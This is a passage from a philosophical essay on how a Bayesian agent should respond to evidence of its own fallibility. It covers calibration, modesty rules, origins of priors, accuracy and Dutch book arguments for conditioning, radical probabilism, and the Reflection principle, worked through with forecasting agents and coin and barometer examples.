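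Schoenfield sketches a way out by distinguishing two kinds of credence. An *instantaneous* credence is what a person would say within a few seconds, and a *reflective* credence is what she would say after careful thought. The pilot's instantaneous credence starts at 0.5, and she normally defers to her reflective credence, as she would to an expert. After the warning, she stops deferring. Her reflective credence also changes, although not by conditioning. Schoenfield compares it to a credence defined as whatever a person would think after reading all the papers within arm's reach. If someone moves a newspaper out of reach, that credence changes, even though the person has learned nothing.

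Schoenfield offers this only as a sketch, but it suits an agent like A, whose doubts are mostly about what a long computation would produce. When A gives the claim about 8,051 a probability of 0.25, it is uncertain what a factoring routine would output, not what rationality requires. It can therefore treat that output as an instrument reading without facing the difficulty about rationality.

Roush's own solution to her trilemma also compares the believer to an instrument, but focuses on its record. She describes an agent's reliability by a *calibration curve*, which gives the objective probability *y* of a claim when the agent's credence in it is *x*. Her rule, which she calls Cal, is

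*P*(*q* | *P*(*q*) = *x* and *PR*(*q* | *P*(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*.

Here *P* stands for the agent's credences and *PR* for objective probability. If A's credence in rain is 0.9, and A learns that it rains on only 70% of the days when it has that credence, it should lower its credence to 0.7. Roush derives the rule from coherence and Lewis's principle that credences should match known objective chances. If A is at least slightly unsure what its credence is, it can coherently believe that the probability of rain is only 0.7 when its credence is 0.9, because its credence and its reliability are now two different functions. Cal then requires A to resolve the mismatch.

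The agent's original reasoning still matters, because it determines which point on the curve applies. Roush contrasts this with a simpler rule, that a person's confidence in a conclusion should equal the expected reliability of her guesses. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Anton is right about what it supports, and both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the simpler rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, however good or bad their reasoning was. Under a revised version, both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence really supports. But Ana has misread the evidence, so she can't tell which conclusion that is. She can follow Cal, because it requires only her own credence and what she knows of her record. Under Cal, an underconfident person may even have to become more confident.

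Recalibrating A instead of replacing it requires little trust in A's reasoning beyond its reading of the log, but it would close only part of the gap with B.

### Should a rule of modesty apply to itself?

Amelia and the agents in these examples become less confident in their views about a subject when they have good evidence that they are likely to get it wrong. Christensen calls this general rule *Modest Believing*. But the rule is a disputed philosophical claim, and people are often wrong about such claims. So the rule seems to require anyone who accepts it to doubt it.

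Elga used this to argue that the rule is inconsistent, and Christensen's 2021 lecture illustrates the argument with a student named Connie. She follows the rule and gives up a theory about justification because most experts reject it. Then she learns that most experts also reject the rule, because they think a rational person holds to her own assessment of the arguments. Connie defers to them again and concludes that she should have kept her original confidence in the theory. The rule appears to require her both to stay doubtful and to become confident again, and a correct rule cannot have inconsistent requirements.

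In 2010 Elga proposed that such a rule should not apply to itself. As Christensen reports it, a modest thinker would let expert disagreement lower her confidence on almost any subject, but would stay fully confident in the rule. Elga held that this exception is not arbitrary, because without it the rule would be inconsistent. Christensen objects that philosophers arrive at theories of rationality by the same kind of thinking that leads them into error elsewhere. A modest person who stayed fully confident in her own theory would have to explain how she had found the truth when so many other experts had missed it.

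An exemption would also limit what A could learn about B. A could doubt its forecasts and comparisons, but not the procedure it uses to lower its confidence in response to evidence of error. If B had a better procedure for doing this, A could not recognise that it was better.

Christensen therefore rejects the exemption and asks what happens to someone who applies the rule to everything. His example is Modini, a beginning philosophy student. When she first meets Newcomb's problem, a disputed puzzle about whether to take one box or two, she is 95% confident that one should take both. She then learns from a survey that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree with her, and lowers her confidence to 75%. Later she meets some older students who defend *Authentic Believing*, the theory that a rational person relies on her own judgement and ignores evidence that she is fallible. She has good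 reason to believe they know more about rationality than she does, and comes to think they are probably right.

Modini nevertheless keeps her credence of 0.75, which she thinks is irrational. Philosophers call this state *epistemic akrasia*, and many think it is never rational. Christensen thinks it can be. If so, there is no contradiction in Connie's case, because the rule requires her to lower her confidence in the theory about justification and to believe that doing so is irrational, but does not require her to raise her confidence again.

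One defence of Modini is that she expects her modest credences to be more accurate than authentic ones, because she will make more mistakes if she ignores evidence of her own fallibility, and she cares more about being right than being rational. Her method would then be immodest in Lewis's sense. Christensen had himself used this kind of defence in the 2021 lecture, in which teachers convince a student that beliefs based on past experience are accurate but irrational. The student sensibly goes on believing that his sandwich won't poison him.

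In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen argues that the defence fails in general. It seems to require the believer to understand how to score the accuracy of credences, and an ordinary modest person may never have heard of a Brier score. His deeper objection is that theories of accuracy are also controversial, so a thoroughly modest person may have good reason to accept a wrong one. Another student, Armod, is like Modini but has also deferred to the older students' view that inaccuracy is the plain distance between credence and truth. By that measure, Armod expects an inaccuracy of 0.375 from his modest credence of 0.75 and only 0.275 from the authentic credence of 0.95, so he can't defend his modesty by saying he expects it to be more accurate.

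Christensen denies that this makes Armod's credence irrational. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should have a credence of 0.6 in heads, even if she accepts the plain-distance measure and so expects a credence of 1 to be more accurate. He adds that philosophers disagree about whether accuracy is closeness to the truth. Some measure a credence's accuracy by how often similar claims are true, and Scott Sturgeon doubts that most credences can be accurate at all.

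He concludes that Armod never needed the defence. People can respond rationally to evidence without thinking about the accuracy of credences. If a die has been rolled many times and landed on two in a sixth of the rolls, it's rational to have a credence of 1/6 that the next roll will be a two. Similarly, if hypoxic people get a calculation right only a sixth of the time, someone who learns that she is hypoxic can rationally have a credence of about 1/6 in her answer. She only needs to understand that people in her condition often become confident of wrong answers.

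This also explains why akrasia is usually irrational. Christensen imagines Stu, who learns that he is hypoxic but stays confident in a calculation he admits is probably irrational. Stu's evidence shows that thinking like his often leads to false conclusions, so he should become less confident even if he has no concept of rationality. Armod, by contrast, has learned only that his credence isn't authentic, which has no more bearing on Newcomb's problem than a die's color has on how it lands. On Christensen's view, evidence that a belief is irrational calls for a change of belief when it is also evidence of something like faulty arithmetic or a failure to learn from experience.

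So A shouldn't abandon its method merely because a respected theory calls it irrational. But choosing a replacement, unlike keeping a belief, requires A to rank the candidates, and a wrong theory of accuracy could make it choose badly. On the 100-day log, B has an average plain-distance error of 0.30. A program that forecasts rain with certainty every day also gets 0.30, and one that rounds B's forecasts to 0 or 1 does better, with 0.22. By Brier score, B does best, with 0.15, compared with 0.22 for the rounding program and 0.30 for the one that always forecasts rain. If A shared Armod's theory, it would reject B's graded forecasts and choose the rounded ones, which are more certain than they should be.

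### Doubt about where a prior came from

A may also have doubts about its prior, which it did not reach by reasoning. Suppose there were a gene for optimism. A woman might learn that she is more hopeful than her brother about a new business only because she inherited their mother's gene and he inherited their father's. They have the same evidence, and neither made an error in reasoning. Still, it seems odd for her to keep her extra confidence once she knows where it came from.

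The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives a formal version of this thought. In the standard models that economists use, everyone knows everyone's prior, so nobody can assign probabilities to how the priors came about. Hanson adds a *pre-prior*, the probabilities an agent would have had before receiving any prior. It covers both ordinary events and the question of who will receive which prior. He then proposes a *pre-rationality* condition. If *q* is an agent's pre-prior and *p* is the prior it receives, then for every event *E*,

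*q*(*E* | I receive *p*, and the others receive their priors) = *p*(*E*).

The agent's prior should be the one it would have reached by conditioning its pre-prior on how nature assigned the priors. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

Suppose the optimism gene gives the woman a prior of 0.8 that the business will succeed, and the pessimism gene would have given her 0.4. The condition then requires *q*(success | optimism gene) = 0.8 and *q*(success | pessimism gene) = 0.4, so her inheriting the optimism gene must be evidence that the business will succeed. But under Mendel's rules, children inherit genes by chance, regardless of how the business will do. If she accepts those rules, her pre-prior must give success the same probability in both cases, so it can't satisfy both equations. To be pre-rational, she would need a prior that doesn't depend on which gene she got.

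Hanson argues that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. Suppose two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is finite, and attribute this to their priors. If both are pre-rational, each must believe that his own prior would have been different only if the chance of a finite universe had been different too. He must also believe that, once he knows his own prior, the other's tells him nothing more about the universe. So neither can think that their priors were just as likely to have been swapped whatever the size of the universe. But ordinary accounts of inheritance and upbringing apply to both astronomers in the same way, so they give neither a reason to treat his own prior as special.

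The argument assumes that an agent can sensibly ask what it would have believed with a different prior. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a rival view, on which a person's prior is part of what makes him who he is. On that view, if Caesar had thought it likely that he would be killed, he would have been someone else. Caesar could not have received another prior, so he has no reason to correct for having received his by chance.

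Aaronson raises a related problem in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Two people who reason about who they might have been will reach different priors unless they agree on the set of agents they could have been. One might include all humans, and the other only those who understand Bayesian reasoning. Requiring them to use the same set assumes that there is a standpoint above both of them, which is the point in dispute.

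### Can an agent correct an arbitrary prior?

Wei Dai, who has discussed Hanson's paper on the forum LessWrong, proposed a test case that Demski takes up in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Suppose the robot is given the 2/3 belief and then learns that a toss decided it. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that the programmer's toss was evidence of how other coins behave, but it has no reason to think so.

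The robot has no reason to change its prior either, because it expects a Brier loss of 0.22 if it keeps 2/3 and 0.25 if it moves to 1/2. Demski still agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position. Anyone watching can see that its confidence in heads is an accident, but the robot can't act on this.

A long run of coin tosses will correct the robot's 2/3 if that number is an average over several hypotheses about how coins behave. But if the robot is certain that every toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, independently of the others, no run of tosses will change its mind.

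Wei Dai complained that Hanson defines pre-rationality without explaining how an agent that lacks it could acquire it. The condition also doesn't determine what credence the woman with the optimism gene should adopt. She could satisfy it with 0.6 or 0.1, as long as she would have had the same credence with either gene. Hanson suggests that an attitude shared by the whole species might be acceptable, and Demski takes him to mean that people should move towards the species average. One of Demski's readers objected that he had no more reason to trust the average than his own prior, and that the species was an arbitrary group.

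Hanson replied that finding a procedure for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too hard a problem to solve all at once, and that he was only adding one constraint to those already known. Demski thinks this misses part of the complaint, because Wei Dai's robot starts out fully rational in the usual Bayesian sense and still has neither a motive nor a method for becoming pre-rational. But he doesn't regard the gap as fatal, and compares Hanson's condition to Nash equilibrium, which was worth defining before anyone could explain how players would reach it. He has more doubt about pre-priors. A real agent doesn't have one, so it's unclear why a condition stated in terms of a pre-prior should influence it.

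Demski's own example shows what an agent would need to correct itself. Cosmic rays sometimes alter the numbers in a robot's memory, which in effect gives it a new prior. Its designers cannot prevent this, but they can choose its initial probabilities so that, when it finds evidence that a ray has hit a particular memory cell, it stops trusting the number there and repairs it. The robot's beliefs already connect how a number got into its memory with whether the number is right, so it has a reason to change and can do so by ordinary conditioning. Wei Dai's robot treats the programmer's toss as irrelevant to every other coin, so learning about the toss doesn't change its beliefs about them. Even the self-repairing robot must be mostly intact to correct itself. If a ray altered the probabilities it uses to recognise damage, the robot might not conclude from evidence of the hit that anything needed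 repair.

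## When would a Bayesian agent prefer to stop updating by Bayes' rule?

A bad prior is one reason for an agent to want a different way of forming beliefs, and a bad updating rule might be another. An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still forecast worse than a much simpler program. Demski thinks such an agent can prefer to change its rule, but there is a proof that an agent planning how to respond to new evidence will choose to update by Bayes' rule.

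### The accuracy argument for conditioning

Greaves and Wallace prove in *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006) that, under certain conditions, an agent expects conditioning to make its later credences more accurate than any other updating rule would. Carr's credal gambles also draw on their work.

In the barometer example, A's prior gives the barometer a 0.4 chance of falling, and A can decide today which credence in rain it will adopt after each reading. If A plans to condition, its credence will be 0.60 after a falling reading and 0.10 after a steady one, and it expects a Brier loss of 0.15. If A plans to ignore the barometer and stay at 0.30, it expects a loss of 0.21. If A plans to overreact to a falling barometer by moving to 0.90, it expects a loss of 0.19.

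The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives the result from strict propriety. A's expected loss from a plan has two parts, one from days when the barometer falls and one from days when it stays steady. A's credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.60, and under a strictly proper score, an agent with that credence expects a greater loss from any other number. By the same argument, 0.10 minimizes expected loss on steady days. Any other plan therefore has a higher expected loss on at least one kind of day and a lower one on neither.

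The proof works for any coherent prior, however foolish. An agent with a terrible prior also expects to do best by conditioning on it.

### What the argument takes for granted

*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) sets out the assumptions behind this argument and several related ones. It assumes that the agent will learn some proposition with certainty, that the propositions it might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and that it already has a credence in each. Philosophers dispute whether learning is always like this, but Pettigrew thinks all sides would accept the assumptions for someone stepping on digital bathroom scales.

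Suppose A can't see the barometer and relies on a harbour keeper, who sometimes sends word that it is falling and otherwise sends nothing. Because he can see the clouds, he reports every fall on days that will turn wet but only half of those on days that will stay dry, so the barometer can fall without A learning of it. If A receives a message and conditions only on the fact that the barometer is falling, A's probability of rain becomes 0.60. But rain follows 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.08), or 75%, of the keeper's messages, so A would do better to move to 0.75.

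Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that the best plan in such cases is to condition on having learned the proposition rather than on the proposition itself. The two plans coincide when the agent is certain that it will learn a proposition if and only if it is true. This result changes what the agent should condition on, but gives it no reason to replace Bayes' rule with another rule.

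Other assumptions matter more to A. The theorem compares only plans that respond to evidence, so it leaves out whatever A might gain by computing for longer. It also evaluates every plan by A's own prior, which may give no credence to the truth. And it assumes that A can carry out its plan, which may be impossible if A will lose some of its evidence.

### When evidence deteriorates

*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) describes agents whose later evidence is less informative than their earlier evidence. In one example, you start building an exact duplicate of your own brain in a vat on Monday, and on Friday you switch it on, with the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On some widely held assumptions about evidence, your evidence then no longer favours your being the original over your being the duplicate. If you always match your beliefs to your present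 evidence, your credence that you are the original falls to about 1/2.

Schwarz argues that you should stay confident. Given what you believed on Monday, nothing you learned during the week was relevant to whether you are an ordinary person. Dropping to 1/2 would also foreseeably make your beliefs less accurate, and it could cost you money. Suppose you are duplicating your whole body, and on Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday you doubt that you did, so you sell the ticket back for 60 cents.

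This is an argument for keeping earlier beliefs rather than matching belief to present evidence. Schwarz says little about conditioning itself, because his cases involve beliefs about who or where one is, which conditioning doesn't handle well.

One of Schwarz's cases gives an agent a reason to plan not to update by Bayes' rule. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You will look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone will put you overnight into the state you would have been in had the chest been empty, so on Wednesday you will be in the same state wherever the treasure is. If you trust your apparent memories, you will be certain that it is in the blue chest, and the expected Brier loss of that belief is 0.67. Schwarz recommends giving each chest a credence of 1/3, as if you had learned nothing, which lowers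 the expected loss to 0.22. An agent that knows its memory will fail can therefore prefer a plan that ignores some of what it learns, because it expects that plan to make its beliefs more accurate.

Schwarz also allows that his principle of keeping earlier beliefs may have exceptions. He mentions agents that have reason to doubt their own rationality and agents that could improve their beliefs without drawing on relevant evidence. Both exceptions could apply to A.

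### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Demski's example in *Reflective Bayesianism* involves no loss of memory. Suppose A is forecasting the tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 1/3 of the time and that it lands heads 2/3 of the time. A starts with a credence of 1/2 in each.

Heads is twice as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If A has seen *d* more heads than tails, the odds are 2^*d* to 1. When *d* is 5, A has a credence of 0.97 that the coin favours heads and forecasts heads with probability 0.66.

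Since the coin is fair, *d* is equally likely to go up or down by one at every toss. This is a random walk, and it returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, A is back at its starting credences, and the next toss moves its credence that the coin favours heads from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. A's credence therefore changes by 1/6 infinitely often and never settles.

Between returns to zero, the walk moves far away from it. After 10,000 tosses, *d* is typically around 100 or −100. So A spends most of its time almost certain of one of the two false hypotheses, and occasionally switches to being almost certain of the other.

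The loss figures for this coin are not Demski's but follow from the definition of the logarithmic score. When A is almost certain, it gives about 2/3 to one side of the coin, which comes up only half the time. Its average loss therefore tends to

½ ln(3/2) + ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.752

per toss. A program that always says 1/2 loses ln 2, or about 0.693. Demski notes that A would be better off settling on equal credences in the two hypotheses, which has the same effect as always saying 1/2, and better still adding the fair coin to its hypotheses.

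### Would the agent want to change?

Demski concludes that a Bayesian agent can prefer these changes to continuing with Bayes' rule. But A judges the options by its own credences, and it gives no credence to the coin being fair. It thinks the coin is biased and that a few dozen tosses will show which way. After that, it expects to lose about 0.637 per toss, the lowest expected loss possible for a coin with a known 2/3 bias, compared with 0.693 if it always says 1/2. So it refuses to switch, even though switching would improve its forecasts.

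A may instead have some credence *e* that the coin is fair, even though its forecasting routine uses only the other two hypotheses. A then expects the routine to lose 0.752*e* + 0.637(1 − *e*) per toss in the long run, which exceeds 0.693 only when *e* is above about 0.49.

| A's credence that the coin is fair | Keep the two-hypothesis routine | Always say 1/2 | Add the fair coin as a third hypothesis |
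|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 0.1 | 0.648 | 0.693 | 0.642 |
| 0.5 | 0.694 | 0.693 | 0.665 |
| 0.9 | 0.740 | 0.693 | 0.687 |

(The figures are the losses per toss that A expects in the long run.)

Adding the fair coin does better than both alternatives for every *e* between 0 and 1. But an agent that conditions on all of its credences already does this. An agent that thinks the coin might be fair but updates as if it couldn't be isn't following Bayes' rule, so when it prefers to add the fair coin, it prefers to follow the rule properly.

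This considerably weakens Demski's claim. A doesn't want to change if it has the credences in his example. If it does want to change, it has other credences, and the change it wants most is to condition on those.

If A gave the fair coin a weight of just 0.01, its total log loss would rise by at most about 0.01, however many tosses it forecast. If the coin turned out to be fair, the change would reduce A's loss by about 0.06 per toss in the long run. A still refuses because it has zero credence in a fair coin, and so expects the change only to increase its loss.

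### Must the truth be among the hypotheses?

In *Radical Probabilism*, an earlier essay by Demski written partly as a dialogue, the advocate of Bayes' rule defends this refusal. He says he knows the coin isn't fair, so he doesn't mind if his method behaves badly in a world he is certain he isn't in. His opponent replies that the real world is too big to be among anyone's hypotheses. Even ideal agents face this problem. If two of them play rock-paper-scissors, neither can have a hypothesis that perfectly predicts the other, since each could work out the prediction and then do something else.

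Theorists call the assumption that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses *realizability*. Conditioning often works without it, as long as one of the agent's hypotheses predicts better than the rest, which Demski calls weak realizability. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Both of A's hypotheses are false, but the one that gives heads a probability of 2/3 is closer, and A's credence in it tends to 1. A then loses about 0.683 per toss. It would lose 0.673 if it knew the true bias, and 0.693 if it always gave heads a probability of 1/2. The fair coin causes trouble because the two hypotheses predict it equally badly, so neither is best.

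A richer set of hypotheses would handle any coin of constant bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which is Carnap's method with λ = 2, gradually learns any such bias. But the opponent in the dialogue then describes a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about 5/6 at the end of each long run of heads and about 1/6 at the end of each long run of tails, so its estimate never settles.

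The Bayesian can add a hypothesis about runs, but the opponent can then invent another sequence. Demski doesn't know who would win in the end. He reports a theorem that no computable prior guarantees convergence when the observations are rich enough, though he says it has many caveats. The exchange shows that an agent shouldn't be certain that its hypotheses include the best one, but not what an agent that is already certain should do.

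### Learning from one's own record

A's log gives it some grounds for suspicion. Suppose the first 100 tosses produce 50 heads. A's average loss is then 0.752, compared with 0.693 if it had always predicted 1/2. Its prior gave only about a 1% chance of getting between 45 and 55 heads.

If A had started with a credence of just 0.01 that the coin was fair, conditioning on those tosses would have raised it to about 0.78. The tosses are 361 times as likely if the coin is fair as under A's original prior.

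Because A has zero credence in a fair coin, it can only conclude that something unlikely has happened. Demski suggests that an agent could instead watch its calibration graph and correct its forecasts when they turn out too high or too low. In A's log, heads comes up about half the time however confidently A forecasts it, so this correction would move A towards 1/2. But A's prior implies that the pattern won't continue, so A has no reason to adopt the correction unless it already trusts its record somewhat, on grounds other than its credences about the coin. A's designers could build in a rule to widen its hypotheses whenever its losses are much higher than it expected. An agent that lacks such a rule and has no credence that its hypotheses are incomplete would not choose to add the rule for this coin.

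### Updates that the agent can't plan

Demski's other reason for departing from Bayes' rule is that an agent can improve its beliefs by thinking. He develops this point using the ideas of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called his own view *radical probabilism* and the view he opposed *dogmatic probabilism*.

*Radical Probabilism* attributes five assumptions to the dogmatic view: (1) an agent's credences change over time; (2) they are coherent at any one time; (3) only observations give the agent a reason to change them; (4) the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes; and (5) observing *E* doesn't change its credences given *E*. Assumptions 4 and 5 imply that, after observing *E*, the agent's new credence in any claim must equal its old credence in that claim given *E*, which is conditioning. Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and dropped the other three.

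He first allowed observations to be uncertain. Suppose A glimpses the barometer in poor light and becomes 80% confident that it is falling. If its credences in rain given each reading stay the same, its new credence in rain is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. This rule, which philosophers call *Jeffrey conditioning*, reduces to ordinary conditioning when the agent is certain of what it saw.

Demski is more interested in what he calls *fluid* updates, in which the conditional credences change too. A mathematician might say that if she saw a convincing proof of a surprising theorem, she wouldn't know what to think until she had considered it carefully. She can't plan her response, because she hasn't yet done the thinking that will produce it. On Jeffrey's view, she can change her mind in almost any way and still be rational, although a credence of zero can never become positive. So A still couldn't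 come to believe that the coin is fair if it had completely ruled that out.

### Which betting arguments survive

The traditional objection to such freedom is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent thinks fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose a bookie knows that if the barometer falls, A will move its probability of rain to 0.90 instead of the 0.60 that Bayes' rule gives. Today he pays A 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and they agree to cancel the deal if the barometer stays steady. If the barometer falls, he sells the ticket back to A for 90 cents, so A loses 30 cents. By adding a side bet on the barometer at odds that A thinks fair, he can make A lose 12 cents whatever the barometer does.

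Demski points out that the bookie has to know in advance how A will update. If A might move to either 0.90 or 0.30, the bookie can't tell whether to buy or sell the ticket today. The argument therefore shows only that an agent that knows how it will respond to the evidence should plan to condition, or to use Jeffrey's rule if its observations are uncertain.

Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion with a stricter argument. The standard arguments assume that an agent's plan allows exactly one response to each piece of evidence, and he sees no good reason for this assumption. Without it, the Dutch book argument allows a plan with several possible responses, provided that the agent is certain of its evidence afterwards and its present credences are a weighted average of the ones it might adopt. If A thinks it equally likely to respond to a falling barometer with a credence of 0.90 or 0.30, the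 average is 0.60 and no bookie can guarantee a profit.

But a plan can avoid a sure loss and still be worse than conditioning. On days when the barometer falls, A expects a Brier loss of 0.24 from conditioning. If chance alone decides whether A says 0.90 or 0.30, A expects a loss of 0.33. If A chooses between them using a calculation whose results are calibrated, so that rain follows 90% of the time when A says 0.90 and 30% of the time when A says 0.30, the expected loss is 0.15. Both plans pass the betting test, but A should prefer only the second to conditioning, because the calculation provides information that the barometer doesn't.

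This is the best case for a non-Bayesian update, but it applies only to an agent with limited computing power, because an agent that had already done every calculation would gain nothing from running one. Demski says he can't imagine being very interested in radical probabilism without this motivation, and he is amazed that Jeffrey arrived at it anyway.

A Bayesian might reply that A could treat the result of the calculation as evidence and condition on it. That works if A has credences about what the result will be and what each result would mean. Demski denies that all gains from thinking can be explained as conditioning of this kind. For example, an agent might apply a rough test to a large number, become almost certain that it is prime, and then have to work out how its other beliefs should change.

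### Does dropping assumptions give stronger guarantees?

Demski argues that rational credences must also eventually settle. Suppose A's credence that the coin favours heads keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. When it is 1/3, a bookie pays A 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin favours heads. When it reaches 2/3, the bookie sells the ticket back for 60 cents. A thinks each trade is good when making it, but loses 20 cents per cycle, and the bookie can repeat the cycle forever.

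A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* objected that this proof needs more than radical probabilism. It also needs either logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, or an agent that can know its credences won't converge. If the agent could know that, an ordinary Bayesian could use the knowledge too. The commenter also asked how radical probabilism could offer guarantees that Bayesianism lacks if it only generalizes Bayesianism.

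The objection is strong. A expects its credence to settle, so a bookie who buys the ticket may never get the chance to sell it back. He can count on another swing only if he knows that the coin is fair, which A doesn't know. Demski rejected the Dutch book for conditioning because it gave the bookie the same kind of advantage.

Demski conceded much of this. He said that radical probabilism is only "mostly a generalization" of Bayesianism, because it adds requirements, and that he had switched between several versions without making clear which he meant. He had not yet learned how versions without logical induction prove convergence or calibration, so he couldn't defend those proofs.

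The same commenter doubted that Dutch books contribute anything. The commenter argued that to decide which bookies are fair, we first need to know what the agent could have worked out, and once we know that, we could describe a good reasoner directly. Demski replied that in logical induction the betting criterion came first and the algorithm followed from it. Without the criterion, he argued, we would have a list of the algorithm's good properties but no explanation for them. He acknowledged that many philosophers now prefer arguments from accuracy, but thinks logical induction is strong evidence that Dutch books are an important organising principle. His reply defends one particular theory of limited reasoners, but it doesn't show that an agent improves its beliefs just by giving up the assumptions behind Bayes' rule, and Demski agreed that the benefits require more than that.

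### How much can an agent gain by rewriting itself?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an agent has little to gain from changing itself without new data or hardware. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI system might rapidly make itself far more intelligent by redesigning itself. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. Benthall thinks that getting more intelligent requires getting better at prediction, so he asks how recalcitrant prediction is.

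Benthall models the predictor as a Bayesian agent and identifies four things it could improve. It could compute its updates more accurately, but no agent can do better than a perfect update. It could compute them faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could use better data, but it has to interact with the world to collect it. The fourth is its prior, which contains whatever bias the agent didn't learn from data, so he concludes that the agent has no intelligent way to alter it.

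The coin example supports his claim for an agent that is certain of its hypotheses. A could improve its forecasts by adding the fair coin to its hypotheses, but it can't reason its way to that change because its prior rules the fair coin out. A designer could have prevented the problem by giving A even a small initial doubt about its hypotheses.

An agent may be far below Benthall's limits on accuracy and speed, so the possible gains could still be large. A could raise its credence in the claim about 8,051 from 0.25 to 1 without any new data by running B's factoring routine on the computer it already has. If A adopted B's prior because B's forecasts had a better record, it would be learning from data, which Benthall's argument allows.

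## If another process will reach better beliefs, why not take them over now?

An agent can only take over beliefs it can identify. Even if it expects another process to form more accurate beliefs than its own, it often has no better estimate to adopt than its current one until that process has run.

### Improvement in an unknown direction

If A plans to condition on the barometer, A's credence in rain will move from 0.30 to either 0.60 or 0.10. The average of these later credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is A's current credence.

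The same holds for any agent that plans to condition. Let *H* be a claim, and let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the things the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. Then

*P*(*E*₁)*P*(*H* | *E*₁) + *P*(*E*₂)*P*(*H* | *E*₂) + … = *P*(*H* and *E*₁) + *P*(*H* and *E*₂) + … = *P*(*H*).

In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, so this is called the *martingale property* of credences. Writers on LessWrong call it conservation of expected evidence.

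*Radical Probabilism* defends the property with a Dutch book that doesn't assume conditioning. Suppose A's credence in rain is 0.70, but A expects its credence tomorrow morning to average 0.80. A bookie pays A 70 cents for a certificate that pays $1 if it rains. He also charges A 80 cents for a second certificate, which pays out tomorrow morning according to A's credence in rain at that time, so 65 cents for a credence of 0.65. A thinks both prices are fair. In the morning, if A's credence is *r*, the bookie pays A *r* dollars on the second certificate and sells the first one back to A for *r* dollars. These payments cancel, so he keeps 10 cents whatever *r* is. If A had expected its credence to fall, the bookie would have made the opposite trades.

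The commenter who questioned Demski's proof of convergence calls this construction fragile. It works only if A has credences about its own later credences and can't adjust the later ones to spoil the bet. An agent with no credences about its future beliefs gives the bookie no price for the second certificate.

For an agent that does think about them, the property explains why it can expect to improve but can't improve yet. A expects B's routine to settle the claim about 8,051, but the possible answers average out to A's current 0.25, so A would be guessing if it moved up or down before running B.

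A would have something to take over if its own credence were 0.70, it expected B's output to average 0.80, and it trusted B. It could then move to 0.80 without running B. However, the equation doesn't determine whether A should correct its credence or its prediction of B's output. An agent that always matched its present beliefs to its predicted ones could end up believing nonsense. It might predict that it will be 93% confident of something, become 93% confident for that reason, and so make its prediction come true.

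### When an agent should defer to its later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that agents should treat their later selves as experts. His principle, *Reflection*, applies Gaifman's condition to the agent's own later credences. If *P*₀ gives the agent's credences now and *P*₁ its credences at some later time, then

*P*₀(*H* | *P*₁(*H*) = *r*) = *r*.

Reflection implies the martingale property but requires more. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in *H* might be sure that its later self will be certain and wrong, with a credence of 1 if *H* is false and 0 if *H* is true. It expects its later credence to average 0.5, so it has the martingale property. But it violates Reflection, because if it learned that its later credence would be 1, it would conclude that *H* is false.

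Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book argument much like the one for conditioning. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples to the principle and explains why the Dutch book argument doesn't overcome them. In Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you knew you would take it, Reflection would require you to be 99% confident already. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would then require you to have a credence of 0.1 that you are eating spaghetti now.

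Briggs's remedy, *Qualified Reflection*, requires an agent to defer to its later credence if it is certain that it will update by conditioning and that everything it learns will be true. Briggs derives this principle from the laws of probability and some idealising assumptions, such as that the agent knows its own present credences. The LSQ taker does not meet these conditions, because the drug will either distort her reasoning or give her false evidence.

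Few agents can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a rule for the others, *Distorted Reflection*:

*P*₀(*H* | *P*₁(*H*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*ᵣ.

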